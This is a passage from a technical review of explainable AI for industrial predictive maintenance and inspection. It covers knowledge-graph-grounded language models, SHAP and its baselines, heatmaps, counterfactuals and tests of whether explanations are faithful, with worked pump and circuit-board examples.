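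*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a system that answers maintenance questions with a large language model and a graph of this kind, built from ISO-style failure specifications and maintenance documents that experts selected. The graph has 63 failure modes in nine categories of equipment, with 210 items and 1,004 links. When a user asks about a machine, the system gives the language model a summary of the sensor data for a fixed period, together with the relevant part of the graph. The language model has to cite the data behind its answer, and a separate program checks that the cited data exist. A simple risk model estimates how the chance of failure would change if, say, a crew serviced a part.

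Shyalika and colleagues checked the graph's links against the specifications using an automatic text comparison, which classified 96% of them as valid. Specialists also reviewed the graph's structure and the questions and answers derived from it. These checks test whether the graph matches the documents, so a plant would still have to find out whether the documents are accurate for its own pumps. Shyalika and colleagues also warn that the graph may miss rare failures and differences between individual machines.

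One of their examples shows how that can go wrong. A Microsoft data set records each failure only as the replacement of a component with a name such as "comp3". In one sample answer, the failure of comp3 on machine 56 on 2 January 2015 is a vibration fault in the rotor or bearing. In another, the same failure is a blockage or valve fault that raises the discharge pressure. A technician would open a different part of the machine in each case. The work orders never recorded the cause, so even a well-built graph attached to them can't recover it.

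The evaluation by specialists was more encouraging. Ten experts rated 22 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which system had produced them:

| Experts' judgement | Language model alone | IndustryAssetEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 46% | 97% |
| Grounding in data, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Severe overclaims | 28% | 2% |

Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.63, so the experts agreed fairly well. But the 22 pairs covered four data sets and five types of question, so each combination had little more than one pair. The ratings also can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the sensor data, the citation check and the risk model, because the language model in the left column had only a written summary of the episode.

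In the automatic tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller language model, adding the graph to the sensor data raised the share of explanation sentences that the evidence supported from 23% to 56%. Part of that gain comes from how the tests measured support, because the evidence included the graph itself. Agreement with the specialists' diagnosis rose only from 71% to 73%, so the graph seems to have improved the explanations much more than the diagnoses. All these tests used recorded data, and Shyalika and colleagues were still preparing a pilot in actual operations.

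### Combining rules or physics with learning

A graph that supplies facts to a language model is one way to use specialists' knowledge. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) reviews neuro-symbolic methods, which combine a neural network with explicit rules or logic. Some build specialists' knowledge more deeply into the model than such a graph does, while others combine the network and the rules or logic more loosely.

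In a series design, the output of one model feeds the next. Stiefelmaier and colleagues (2024) first used a physical model to predict sensor readings. In a healthy machine, the differences between predicted and actual readings should be close to zero, but errors in the physical model also produce differences. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to remove the effect of these errors, and then looked for a shift in the remaining differences. This worked better than the physical model alone, but no better than a similar design that replaced the network with a simpler statistical method.

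Lee and Kim (2025) used a machine's known rotating speed to train a network that condenses each vibration recording into a list of numbers. They added six standard vibration statistics, such as the peak and the average, to that list. A separate program then flagged recordings that lay far from the rest. According to Hamilton and Ali, precision and recall were above 95% under varying operating conditions, even though the training data had no fault labels.

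Rules can also become part of the network. An ordinary rule treats "vibration is high" as true or false, but training a network requires values that can change gradually. Fuzzy logic provides them by letting a statement be partly true. If "vibration is high" is 0.8 true and "temperature is high" is 0.6 true, one common version of "and" multiplies them, giving 0.48, while another takes the smaller value, 0.6. Li and colleagues (2024) used a layer of such logic in their Deep Expert Network for bearing faults. Its inputs are calculations that vibration engineers already use, such as splitting a signal into frequencies. After training, they removed the weaker connections, which left a tree that a person can follow from the signal to the diagnosis. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque models they compared it with.

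Physics can enter through the loss function, the measure of error that a network reduces during training. Ren and colleagues (2023) did this for a chiller, the machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce readings from normal operation and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. They added a penalty for breaking the laws of thermodynamics. In simplified form,

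loss = reconstruction error + w × violation of physical laws

where w sets how much the laws count. One such law is that the heat a chiller gives off must equal the heat it takes from the water plus the energy its compressor puts in, apart from small losses. On data from a real chiller plant, the penalty reduced false alarms by 77.4% and raised the fault detection rate by 14%. A penalty is only as good as its rule, however. Conservation of energy is safe to enforce, but a plant's rule of thumb about normal temperature may be wrong, and a high w would then teach the network the same mistake.

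In the most abstract design, developers turn the rules into lists of numbers that the network processes along with the data. Liao and colleagues (2025) did this with if-then rules in their Deep Knowledge Augmented Belief Network. In tests on public bearing data, the network balanced accuracy, computing requirements and ease of interpretation well.

These results do not show that such designs match the best opaque models in daily use. Most come from test rigs and public data. The chiller result is closer to practice, but that study compared its model with the same kind of network without the physics. Hamilton and Ali acknowledge that maintenance has few neuro-symbolic applications so far, and the earlier reviews they summarise call for more testing in real plants. Of more than 3,000 studies they selected, only 18 mentioned knowledge graphs or ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of equipment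 and faults. That count is rough, because a language model classified the studies from their titles and abstracts. The case for using physics is strongest where a plant has few recorded failures, since physical laws can make up for some of the missing examples. An engineer can easily test this by training a model with and without the physical penalty and comparing the two on failures from a later year.

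### Learning about the process from the model

All these methods assume that specialists already understand the process, but Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* that often nobody understands it fully. Many companies install sensors first and only later ask what they could learn from the data. The data are then noisy, incomplete and unlabelled, and the process behind them is undocumented, which makes the data themselves "a black box". A model that predicts well must have learned something about the process. Bobek and colleagues think explanations should help specialists discover what the model has learned, whereas most current methods mainly help developers debug it.

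They add that an explanation that only repeats what the specialist already knew is closer to a confirmation than a discovery. An explanation that contradicts what she knows may be a discovery, but it may also come from a loose sensor, so she needs to be able to challenge it and compare it with her own knowledge. In their example, some rule-based methods for metro trains can identify the sensor or module that is behaving abnormally but not the root cause, and an imprecise explanation can lead a crew to leave the faulty component in place.

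This is a position paper based on the authors' projects in steel, vehicles, metro trains and wind farms, and it doesn't measure how much specialists learned. It does point out that a model penalized for breaking the specialists' rules is less likely to show them where those rules are wrong. Plants can reduce this risk by enforcing only well-established physics during training, then checking the trained model against rules of thumb to find cases where its output conflicts with the specialists' views.

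### What specialists can't or won't write down

Some knowledge is hard to put into a table. Inspectors also use touch and sound, and a technician may recognise a bad bearing by its noise without being able to describe it. *The knowledge dimension of manufacturing transfers*, based on three case studies and 59 interviews about moving production to new sites, found that it is often hard to explain what operators know or why their methods work. It argues that companies plan for the knowledge used in normal operations but neglect what operators need to know when something unusual happens. Predictive maintenance depends heavily on those situations.

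Specialists can put much of this knowledge into words in the right setting, though. An inspector who can't define an acceptable joint in a meeting room may explain it easily to a trainee with two joints in front of them. Johnson and colleagues drew out inspectors' knowledge by analysing the inspection task step by step. Rosário, Kipper and colleagues (2015), in *Methodology for acquisition of collective tacit knowledge*, collected what workers knew about the causes of defects and reported that rework costs fell by $17,780.95 between August 2010 and October 2011. The amount is small, and other changes in the factory during that period could have contributed.

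Specialists may have reasons not to share what they know. Johnson and colleagues want to capture inspectors' knowledge partly to help design automated inspection, so an inspector who explains her work well may be helping to replace herself. Her company may also claim her knowledge as its own. The Cisco blog post *From Tacit Knowledge to Explicit Knowledge* says the experience of long-serving staff "belongs to the company", even though it exists only in their heads.

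Labelling can also expose individual inspectors. Franceschini and colleagues recommend independent verdicts partly because they let a company evaluate each inspector and identify "outliers" who may need training. That is useful for quality control, but an inspector who expects to be marked as an outlier has a reason to guess her colleagues' verdicts and match them. Kappa would then rise without the labels improving. A factory that wants honest disagreement can remove names from the labelling data and agree in writing, before the work starts, not to use the data to assess staff.

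## Choosing how the system gives its reasons

Developers can present the reasons for an alarm in several forms, from a readable rule to a paragraph of text. A plant should choose among them by the questions its people ask, because a specialist can check different things with each. One small example covers most of them. Suppose a model predicts the risk that a pump will fail within a month from two inputs, vibration and bearing temperature, and treats each as either normal or raised:

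| Vibration | Temperature | Predicted failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 |
| Raised | Normal | 0.40 |
| Normal | Raised | 0.20 |
| Raised | Raised | 0.80 |

The monitor creates a work order when the risk exceeds 0.50. Today both readings count as raised, and a technician wants to know why she has to open the pump.

### Rules and trees

This model is small enough to write as a decision tree. The first branch splits on vibration and the next on temperature, and each path ends in a risk. The reason for today's alarm is the path the readings followed, for example "vibration above 4.5 millimetres per second, temperature above 80 °C, risk 0.80". To build such a tree, software tries many splits, keeps the one that best separates the machines that failed from those that didn't, and repeats the search within each group.

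The technician can check both conditions with a portable meter and a thermometer. An engineer can also read the branches that did not apply today and catch any that make no sense before anyone relies on them.

Decision trees become hard to read as they grow. One with ten levels of splits can have 1,024 end points. Their sharp limits are another weakness, because a change in vibration from 4.49 to 4.51 can at least double the predicted risk even though the bearing is in the same condition.

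A short rule can also be unreadable. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rules that an earlier system generated for an air leak on a Porto metro train. One has the form "if B1_TP3 > 7345 and B5_MC > 1925, then RE = 1.8116". TP3 is a pressure sensor, MC is the motor current, the prefixes mark a coded version of the readings, and RE is the error of an autoencoder. The logic is simple, but a mechanic can't check the coded value 7345 against any gauge.

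### Feature attribution

For an opaque model, developers most often use feature attribution, usually in the form of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The share of input i in a prediction is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have a baseline value. In words, the method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the prediction changes when it adds i, and averages these changes.

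Two inputs allow only two orders, so each has a weight of ½. With a healthy pump as the baseline, the shares are

vibration = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.45

temperature = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.25

The Shapley values, 0.45 for vibration and 0.25 for temperature, sum to 0.70, which is the rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.80. Shapley values always add up to the total change. Vibration alone raises the risk by 0.30 and temperature alone by 0.10, and the other 0.30 appears only when both are raised. The formula splits that part equally between the two, so a technician who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell that the combination adds as much risk as vibration alone.

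The exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as inputs are added, because N inputs form 2^N groups. There are 65,536 groups for 16 sensors, and the number for the 336 inputs of the Porto system described below has more than 100 digits. Software therefore samples the groups or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

#### Shares of a prediction are not causes

The technician can see from the shares that she should start with the vibration meter, but not what is wrong with the pump. A worn bearing may raise both the vibration and temperature readings. If she blew cold air at the housing until the temperature looked normal, the predicted risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, but the bearing would be just as worn. Kapetanas, Weissenfeld and colleagues (2025) also write in *Explainable AI for Industrial Predictive Maintenance in the UNDERPIN Manufacturing Dataspace* that SHAP measures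 contributions to the model's prediction, not to the real outcome, and that engineers cannot use it for causal analysis.

Kapetanas and colleagues recommend adding effect curves. To draw one, software takes each recorded moment, replaces one input with a series of values, and records the model's prediction for each value. Each moment produces one line, and the average of the lines shows the typical effect. In their model of a wind turbine's bearing temperature, the average curve for generator speed is flat up to about 1,000 revolutions a minute and then rises. This is more useful to an engineer than a ranking, but they treat the bend as a real operating limit, although an effect curve, like SHAP, describes only the model's behaviour. They also interpret the spread between lines as differences between turbines, when all their data came from one turbine and each line represents a different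 moment.

Shapley values can attribute a fault to a healthy sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied detectors that score how improbable a set of readings is. They proved that when sensors vary independently, a test on the Shapley value gives the same results as a test on each sensor's own score, which takes far less computing. When two sensors are related and only the second is faulty, the Shapley test can also flag the first, with a probability that approaches one as the fault grows.

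An invented case shows why. Two thermometers on one bearing normally move together, with a correlation of 0.9. The first reads exactly its average, and the second reads six standard deviations too high. Leaving out small constants, the improbability score is 0 for the first reading alone, 18 for the second alone and 94.7 for the pair, because the readings should have matched. The first thermometer's share of the pair's score is ½ × (0 + 94.7 − 18), or about 38, which is 40% of the total even though its reading is average. Printing each sensor's own score beside its share would show the technician that the first reading is normal on its own.

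#### How the baseline changes the shares

The shares of 0.45 and 0.25 explain why this pump looks riskier than a healthy one. Suppose instead that the pump has vibrated for years because of its foundation, and the engineer makes that its baseline. The risk then starts at 0.40, and temperature gets the whole of the rise to 0.80. SHAP usually averages over a set of background records, and if half of these have raised vibration, the order of the two inputs reverses:

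| Baseline | Starting risk | Share of vibration | Share of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings normal | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Vibration already raised | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Half the records of each kind | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.325 |

The model and today's readings are the same in all three rows. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result. For example, if every sensor on a pump reads zero, the pump is switched off in a freezing room.

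Software also needs a way to fill in the inputs outside the group. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes drawing these values at random from drawing values that fit the other readings. Random draws can combine the flow of a pump at full speed with the motor current of an idle one, and nobody knows whether the model's prediction for that combination is reliable. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background records that resemble the anomaly. A pump monitor could likewise use records at a similar speed and load. Developers should print the chosen baseline next to the shares, in words such as "compared with this pump in March".

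### Two kinds of heatmap

On the circuit-board line, an inspector may see a map with a red patch over a solder joint. The red can mean either that this area influenced a classifier's score or that it looks unlike sound boards. Software computes these two kinds of map in quite different ways.

Grad-CAM is a common method for mapping which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on. It starts with a network trained on boards labelled good or defective, and uses the coarse grids in the network's last layers, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. It weights each grid by how strongly the defect score would change if the grid's values rose slightly, adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive parts and stretches the result over the photograph. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide and the grid has seven cells on each side, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is much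 wider than a hairline crack.

Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. Moving a 32-pixel patch in steps of eight pixels takes 625 runs for each image. Integrated gradients gradually turns a plain image, often a black one, into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. Pixels that already match the plain image get almost no credit, so the method can overlook a dark crack if the plain image is black.

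*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies in industry and medicine, found that gradient-based methods are fast enough for near real-time inspection but locate defects coarsely. Methods that alter the image, such as occlusion, give more detail but are slower and less robust. A production line could use a gradient map for every rejected board and run occlusion only when an inspector disputes a rejection.

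An anomaly heatmap needs no examples of defects. One common way to make it has five steps:

1. Engineers photograph several hundred sound boards under the same light and align the images.
2. A network trained on general photographs turns each small patch into a list of numbers that describes its shapes and texture, and the software stores these lists in a library.
3. The software converts a new board in the same way.
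4. For each patch, it finds the most similar entry in the library and calculates the distance to it.
5. It colours each patch by its distance, and the largest distance becomes the board's anomaly score.

In step 4, suppose two numbers describe each patch, although real systems use hundreds. The nearest library entry is (0.3, 0.6). An ordinary joint at (0.3, 0.5) is 0.1 away from it, while a cracked one at (0.9, 0.1) is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78, away. Another approach colours the places that an autoencoder trained on defect-free boards reproduces badly.

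The inspector can compare the flagged patch with the most similar defect-free one and see how they differ, but the difference may not matter. For example, harmless flux residue will show up red on the anomaly map if none of the defect-free boards had any. A classifier trained on accurate labels might ignore the residue, but it might also miss a type of defect that was absent from its training data. An anomaly map has a better chance of showing such a defect.

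The two maps also fail in different ways. If most of the defective boards in the training data came from one fixture, the classifier may have learned to recognise the fixture's clamp, and its map may turn red at the edge of the board, far from any solder. This helps the engineer debug the network, but it would only confuse the inspector. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion to a classifier of metal castings to see whether it relied on physically meaningful regions. The study did not include tests with operators.

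With either map, some software rescales the colours in each image so that the highest value is always red, which puts a red spot even on boards without defects. A fixed scale for all boards avoids this.

### Similar past cases

Software can use the same lists of numbers to search an archive. It converts today's vibration recording into such a list, calculates its distance from every stored recording and returns the nearest ones with their work orders. The technician might see that crews found a cracked outer ring in four of the five most similar cases and nothing wrong in the fifth. She can read their findings, look at their photographs and call the colleague who did the job.

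This form depends on the archive more than the other forms do. The search always returns five cases, even if the pump has a fault that nobody has recorded and the nearest case is far away, so the display should show each case's distance. Two recordings may also be close because they share a shaft speed rather than a fault.

In most systems, the search for similar cases is separate from the model's prediction, so the cases it finds are evidence about the pump, not about how the model reached its prediction. Prototype networks instead calculate their score from the input's similarity to a limited number of learned examples, so the examples are part of how the model reaches its prediction. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* reports that these networks involve a trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance.

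### What would have to differ

A counterfactual describes the smallest change to the inputs that would clear the alarm. Software searches for new values x′ that keep

distance(x, x′) as small as possible, with risk(x′) ≤ 0.50

In the example, the alarm clears if the vibration returns to normal, which leaves a risk of 0.20, or if the temperature does, which leaves 0.40. Changing the temperature alone is enough, even though it had the smaller Shapley share. If the threshold were 0.30, only the change in vibration would clear the alarm. A planner who wants to know how close the case is to the limit therefore learns more from a counterfactual than from Shapley shares.

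Counterfactual explanations also work for remaining useful life. For example, a bearing's vibration might be 5.5 millimetres per second and growing by 0.5 a week towards a limit of 7. The bearing has three weeks left, which triggers an alarm because the plant's threshold is four weeks. The alarm would clear if the vibration were 5.0, or if it were growing by 0.375 a week. The technician can measure again to see whether the reading was 0.5 too high.

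The search may return a change nobody can make, such as a younger bearing, or a combination that cannot occur, such as more flow at a lower speed with the same pipework. Engineers can exclude these by listing which inputs can change and how they depend on each other. This doesn't solve the problem of cause, because blowing cold air on the housing still counts as a solution. Several changes may clear the alarm, and showing only one suggests that it is the only remedy.

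### Explanations in sentences

Text can come from fixed templates or from a language model. Amin's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Bridging the Gap*, uses templates to turn Shapley shares into sentences for engineers who don't know machine learning. The program checks whether an input's share is positive or negative and whether the input's value is above or below average. Each of the four combinations has its own sentence, such as "a low value of this input lowers the prediction". The same data always produce the same text, so an engineer can test every sentence in advance.

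Even simple sentences about shares are easy to get wrong. One of Amin's models predicts the position of a pump's thrust bearing, which holds the shaft in place lengthwise, partly from the bearing's previous position. Across the data, a higher previous position goes with a higher prediction, but for one reading with a negative share, Amin writes that an increase in the previous position would reduce the prediction. That can't be right for a linear model, in which raising an input always moves the prediction in the same direction. A below-average reading would have produced a negative share.

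A language model can combine sources, adapt to the reader and respond to follow-up questions, none of which a template does well. Developers give it the score, the shares, the readings and perhaps some old work orders, and it generates an explanation one likely word at a time. But unless it also made the prediction, it is describing another model's output from the material in its prompt. If the prompt contains only a raised vibration and a raised temperature, the text may still name old grease as the cause, because old grease often appears near such words in maintenance documents. The maintenance system of Shyalika and colleagues reduces this risk by requiring citations to data. A technician can then check each cited reading and work order, and she should treat any cause without a citation as a guess. Measuring how often such accounts are false requires tests of faithfulness.

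### Translating model inputs into parts of a train

The inputs that help a model most are often unfamiliar to mechanics. The Porto system monitors the unit that supplies a metro train with compressed air, using 16 signals recorded once a second. For each signal, García-Méndez and colleagues calculate six figures, including the average, the quartiles and a frequency measure, over sliding windows of four lengths between about two and 23 minutes. Together with the original signals, this gives 400 inputs, and they keep 336. The model is a forest of 50 trees that continues to learn as data arrive.

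To explain a prediction, the program follows the reading's path through the trees, counts how often each input is above the limit at a branch, and lists the five inputs with the highest counts. For an air leak in the dryer, the list starts with "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window". FFT is the frequency calculation, Reservoirs is the pressure in the air tanks, and Q1-size refers to the shortest window. A data scientist can use this to debug the model, but a mechanic can't measure it with a gauge.

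The same explanation then lists the sensors that have shown significant change: the dryer's pressure sensor for more than 30 minutes, a second pressure sensor for more than 15 and the reservoirs for more than 10. It also lists the flowmeter and the reservoirs as having had abnormal values for over two minutes. A dashboard for maintenance staff shows the value and status of each important sensor, with plots of its normal and abnormal behaviour. The mechanic can compare these with the train's gauges and listen for a leak.

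The translation loses accuracy. The program counts only branches where a value is above the limit, although an air leak may well show up as a pressure that is too low. The lists of sensors also don't match, so a mechanic might reasonably ask which sensor triggered the alarm. For the same prediction, the text lists oil temperature among the model's most representative sensors but not among those with abnormal patterns, while the dryer's pressure sensor appears only among those with abnormal patterns.

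García-Méndez and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.6%, but the data contain only three failures. The model also learned from each reading right after classifying it, so it had usually just seen nearly identical readings from the same failure. They did not test the explanations with maintenance staff, and they plan to collect productivity data from the operator later.

### Drawing reasons on the engineer's own chart

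Amin's thesis goes further in using a form that specialists already know, the pump curve. It plots the pressure increase a pump delivers against its flow and marks the point of best efficiency. Running far from that point wears the pump faster. Amin places each prediction for a power plant's feed-water pumps on this curve and colours it by the sum of its Shapley shares. Predictions with a sum above zero are red, for conditions that operators should avoid. Those with a sum below zero are green, for safe operation, and those with a sum of exactly zero are cyan.

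An engineer can see at a glance which combinations of flow and pressure the model associates with bearing movement. However, red means only that predicted movement is above average. Shapley shares always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which here is the average prediction in the training data, so Amin could have found the colours by subtraction, without any Shapley values. A plant that ran its pumps gently all year would still get red points. Amin also trained separate models for normal running and for refuelling. If each has its own average, a green point during refuelling may involve more bearing movement than a red one in normal running. If the points were coloured by an engineer's limit for bearing movement instead, red would mean excessive movement, as it now appears to.

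With no pump experts available to judge the explanations, Amin compared the colours with ones derived from the affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power. The two sets of colours matched on 71.2% of points. If each method coloured about half the points red and the rest green, they would match on about 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42.

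### Asking engineers what they want to know

Research at the German chipmaker Infineon started from the engineers' questions. The system performs virtual metrology, which means predicting a wafer's properties from the sensor data of the machine that processed it, instead of measuring every wafer. *Explainable Virtual Metrology in Semiconductor Industry* (Mević, 2025) used 104 process parameters to predict the resistivity, resistance and thickness of a thin metal film at 17 points on each wafer.

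Mević's explanation method is designed for models with many outputs. It selects inputs that correlate strongly with the outputs and weakly with each other, then measures how well a combination of the predicted outputs can reproduce each input. The resulting correlation is the input's importance for the model as a whole. Its importance for a single wafer is that correlation multiplied by the input's value. On a public data set, the method took 1.9 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for SHAP.

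The program's list of inputs is not the only plausible one. Only three of the 18 inputs it selected were among the 10 the experts had chosen, yet a decision tree predicted equally well with either list or with all 104 inputs. When many sensors carry the same information, different lists can be equally accurate, so an engineer who sees an unfamiliar list can't conclude that either she or the model is wrong. Correlation is also a poor guide to causes. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025) criticises the chip-making practice of doing root-cause analysis as a by-product of virtual metrology, often by correlating one variable at a time, which gives only weak signals.

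Eighty volunteers rated Mević's explanations 3.25 out of 5 on average. They were adults with at least a high-school education, and 57 had experience with AI, but the paper doesn't describe them as process engineers.

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) then interviewed four engineers at the company for about 15 minutes each. None asked for attribution scores. The two who run the daily process wanted to know what was wrong and where to look, whether inputs were within their limits, and whether the system had detected recent maintenance or a change of recipe. The two who develop new processes wanted to know how the system reasoned, how confident it was, whether it had enough data for unusual cases, and what would happen if they changed a parameter.

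Mević and Krivić acknowledge that four people at one company can't represent an industry. The interview questions also didn't include any sample explanations, and people seldom ask for a kind of chart they haven't seen. Still, the interviews suggest an easy first step that the pump project lacked. Before its developers choose a method, a plant can ask a few specialists what they would want to know after an alarm. Some of the answers will require no explanation method. If specialists want to know whether a technician replaced a sensor yesterday, the system only has to display the entry from the maintenance log.

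The table below adapts Mević and Krivić's pairing of questions and explanations to four users. The rows for the operator and the reliability engineer draw on the interviews, while those for the technician and the auditor follow from how each form of explanation works.

| User | Question | Form | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where is the fault on this board? | Anomaly heatmap on a fixed scale, beside a sound board | Magnifier or X-ray |
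| Operator | Is the system itself working properly? | Inputs against their limits, date of the last validation, recent maintenance | Run a board with a known defect |
| Technician | What should I measure or open first? | Named sensors against normal ranges, with similar past cases and their distances | Portable meter, grease sample, old work orders |
| Reliability engineer | What drives the predicted risk? | Shapley shares with the baseline in words, plus effect curves | Known physics, or a controlled change on one machine |
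| Reliability engineer | What would clear the alarm, and how sure is the model? | Counterfactual limited to possible changes, with a confidence range | New measurement, results on similar machines |
| Auditor | Why did the system reject this batch, and would it do so again? | The rule or tree itself, or for an opaque model the stored inputs, model version, threshold and raw explanation | Run the stored case again |

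## Checking whether the reasons given are true

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model relied on, but the model may still have relied on the wrong thing. Engineers therefore need to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether the factors it relied on fit how the machine works.

Suppose engineers trained a bearing monitor on recordings of cracked and healthy bearings. All the cracked ones came from a test rig beside a transformer, which made everything near it vibrate 100 times a second, and the network learned to recognise that hum. It now raises an alarm on a pump that does have a cracked outer ring and also stands near a transformer. The technician might see either of these explanations:

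| Explanation | True of the model? | Fits the pump? |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong vibration at 100 a second" | Yes | No, because this bearing knocks 90 times a second |
| "Strong knock at 90 a second, typical of a cracked outer ring" | No | Yes |

The first explanation is useful to an engineer because it exposes a bad model. The second is more likely to mislead because everything the technician can check supports it. She measures the knock, opens the pump and finds the crack. This confirms the diagnosis but does not test the explanation, and the network will miss the same crack in a pump with no transformer nearby.

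### Altering the inputs that the explanation names

If a model relied on an input, changing that input should usually change its output. A plant can test this in four steps:

1. Save the readings behind an alarm, along with the model's score.
2. Replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with values from the same machine in a healthy period, at a similar speed and load. Record how far the score falls.
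3. Restore them, replace the same number of other inputs chosen at random, and record the fall again.
4. Repeat this for 50 alarms and count how often the named inputs caused the larger fall.

An explanation that picked inputs at random would win about 25 times out of 50. Winning 45 times is strong evidence that the explanation identifies inputs the model uses, but 28 wins could easily be luck.

An input that matters can appear to have no effect when it is replaced alone. Suppose a model raises an alarm when either of two thermometers on a bearing exceeds 80 °C, and both read 85. Replacing one reading changes nothing because the other still triggers the alarm. Engineers should therefore also replace related inputs together. The choice of replacement values can also distort the result. A row of zeros in the middle of a vibration recording creates a sudden jump, and the score may rise because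 the network responds to the jump as it would to a knock.

Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, ran a test of this kind on crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire. A random forest used 500 force readings from each press stroke to classify the joint as good, missing strands of wire, or crimped onto the insulation, and was right for 95.9% of the test joints. The researchers used SHAP to give each reading a share of the prediction and averaged the shares over the four phases of the stroke.

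To check these results, they trained 42 new models, each on data in which they had altered one or more phases using zeros, random values or deletion. Accuracy fell to 86.1% when they altered only the compression phase, but stayed fairly close to the original when they altered any other single phase.

Retraining solves the problem of unrealistic values, because each new model learns that the altered readings contain no information. The result shows that the compression phase contains information the other phases can't replace, but not that the original model used it. To test the model it runs, a plant has to alter the inputs without retraining.

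Averaging the shares also gave a misleading order. The phases differ in length, and Shapley shares add up, so a phase's total effect is its average share multiplied by its number of readings. For joints with missing strands, this gives:

| Phase | Readings | Average share per reading | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 75 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |
| Rolling in | 75 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Compression | 195 | 0.0017 | 0.33 |
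| Springback | 155 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The operator's display uses the averages, so for a typical joint with missing strands it would highlight the rolling-in phase. But the compression phase moved the prediction more than twice as far as rolling in did, a result that also agrees better with the retraining test. The display would have pointed the operator to the wrong phase even if the SHAP values were accurate.

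An explanation can also suggest a change to the model that engineers can test. Jutte and Odyurt (2026) split industrial sensor data into components and used SHAP to see how each one affected the predictions. They concluded that the model had too little context and gave it a longer stretch of data. Comparing the old and new models on held-out data would show whether such a conclusion was right.

### Repeating explanations and comparing methods

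Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling can give different results for the same readings. An engineer should therefore start by running the software several times on the same alarm. If the share attributed to vibration is 0.45 in one run and 0.30 in the next, the software needs more samples.

The next step is to make small changes that shouldn't matter. She can take 20 recordings within ten minutes while the pump runs steadily, or add noise no larger than the sensor's stated error. If the score barely moves but the top-ranked sensor keeps changing, the technician shouldn't use the ranking to decide what to open first. Some changes in the ranking are genuine, though, because a reading that crosses a decision tree's limit follows a different branch.

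Stability can't show that an explanation is true. A program that printed "check the bearing" after every alarm would be perfectly stable.

Comparing methods has a similar limit. Two methods may agree because both use the same unsuitable baseline. They may also disagree without either being wrong, since a Shapley share and a counterfactual describe different things about a model. The engineer can still use a disagreement to decide which inputs to alter next.

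### Planting a known fault or a false clue

Engineers can learn more from a case where they already know the answer. They can take a recording of a healthy pump and add short bursts copied from a cracked bearing, spaced so that 90 occur each second. The score should rise, and the explanation should identify the knock. They can then repeat the test with 100 bursts a second. If the score rises just as much, the model isn't responding specifically to this bearing's knock rate. On the circuit-board line, they can paste a photographed crack onto an image of a good solder joint, then do the same with harmless flux residue.

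A developer can test an explanation method by planting a false clue in the training data. The developer copies the data and adds a small grey square to the corner of every photograph of a defective board. A network trained on this copy will probably learn to look for the square. To confirm this, the developer adds the square to photographs of 100 boards without defects. If the network rejects 95 of them, the developer knows it relied on the square, and a faithful heatmap should be red in that corner. If the heatmap marks solder joints instead, the explanation method has failed, even if the heatmap looks sensible.

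This result applies only to the explanation method on the altered network. The method may do better or worse on the production network, so the plant still has to test that network by changing its inputs.

### Comparing the explanation with a bearing's fault frequency

Bearings are a good test case because physics predicts the vibration rate a crack should cause, independently of the model. For the pump's bearing, the formula gives 90 knocks a second, so a model that detects the crack for the right reason should rely mainly on vibration at that rate.

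Attribution methods assign each input value a share of the network's output. A network that reads raw vibration takes in thousands of values, and an engineer can't interpret a share for each one. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, solved this by expressing the shares in terms of the envelope spectrum, which vibration engineers already use. Each knock in the machine makes the metal ring briefly. The envelope is a curve that follows the strength of the vibration, so it rises with each burst, and its spectrum has a peak at the rate of the knocks.

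They added a calculation in front of the network that rebuilds the raw recording from its envelope spectrum, keeping all the other information in the recording fixed. The network itself doesn't change, but an attribution method can now treat the frequencies of the envelope as the inputs. The result is a simple measure:

informative share = attribution at the fault frequency and its multiples / total attribution

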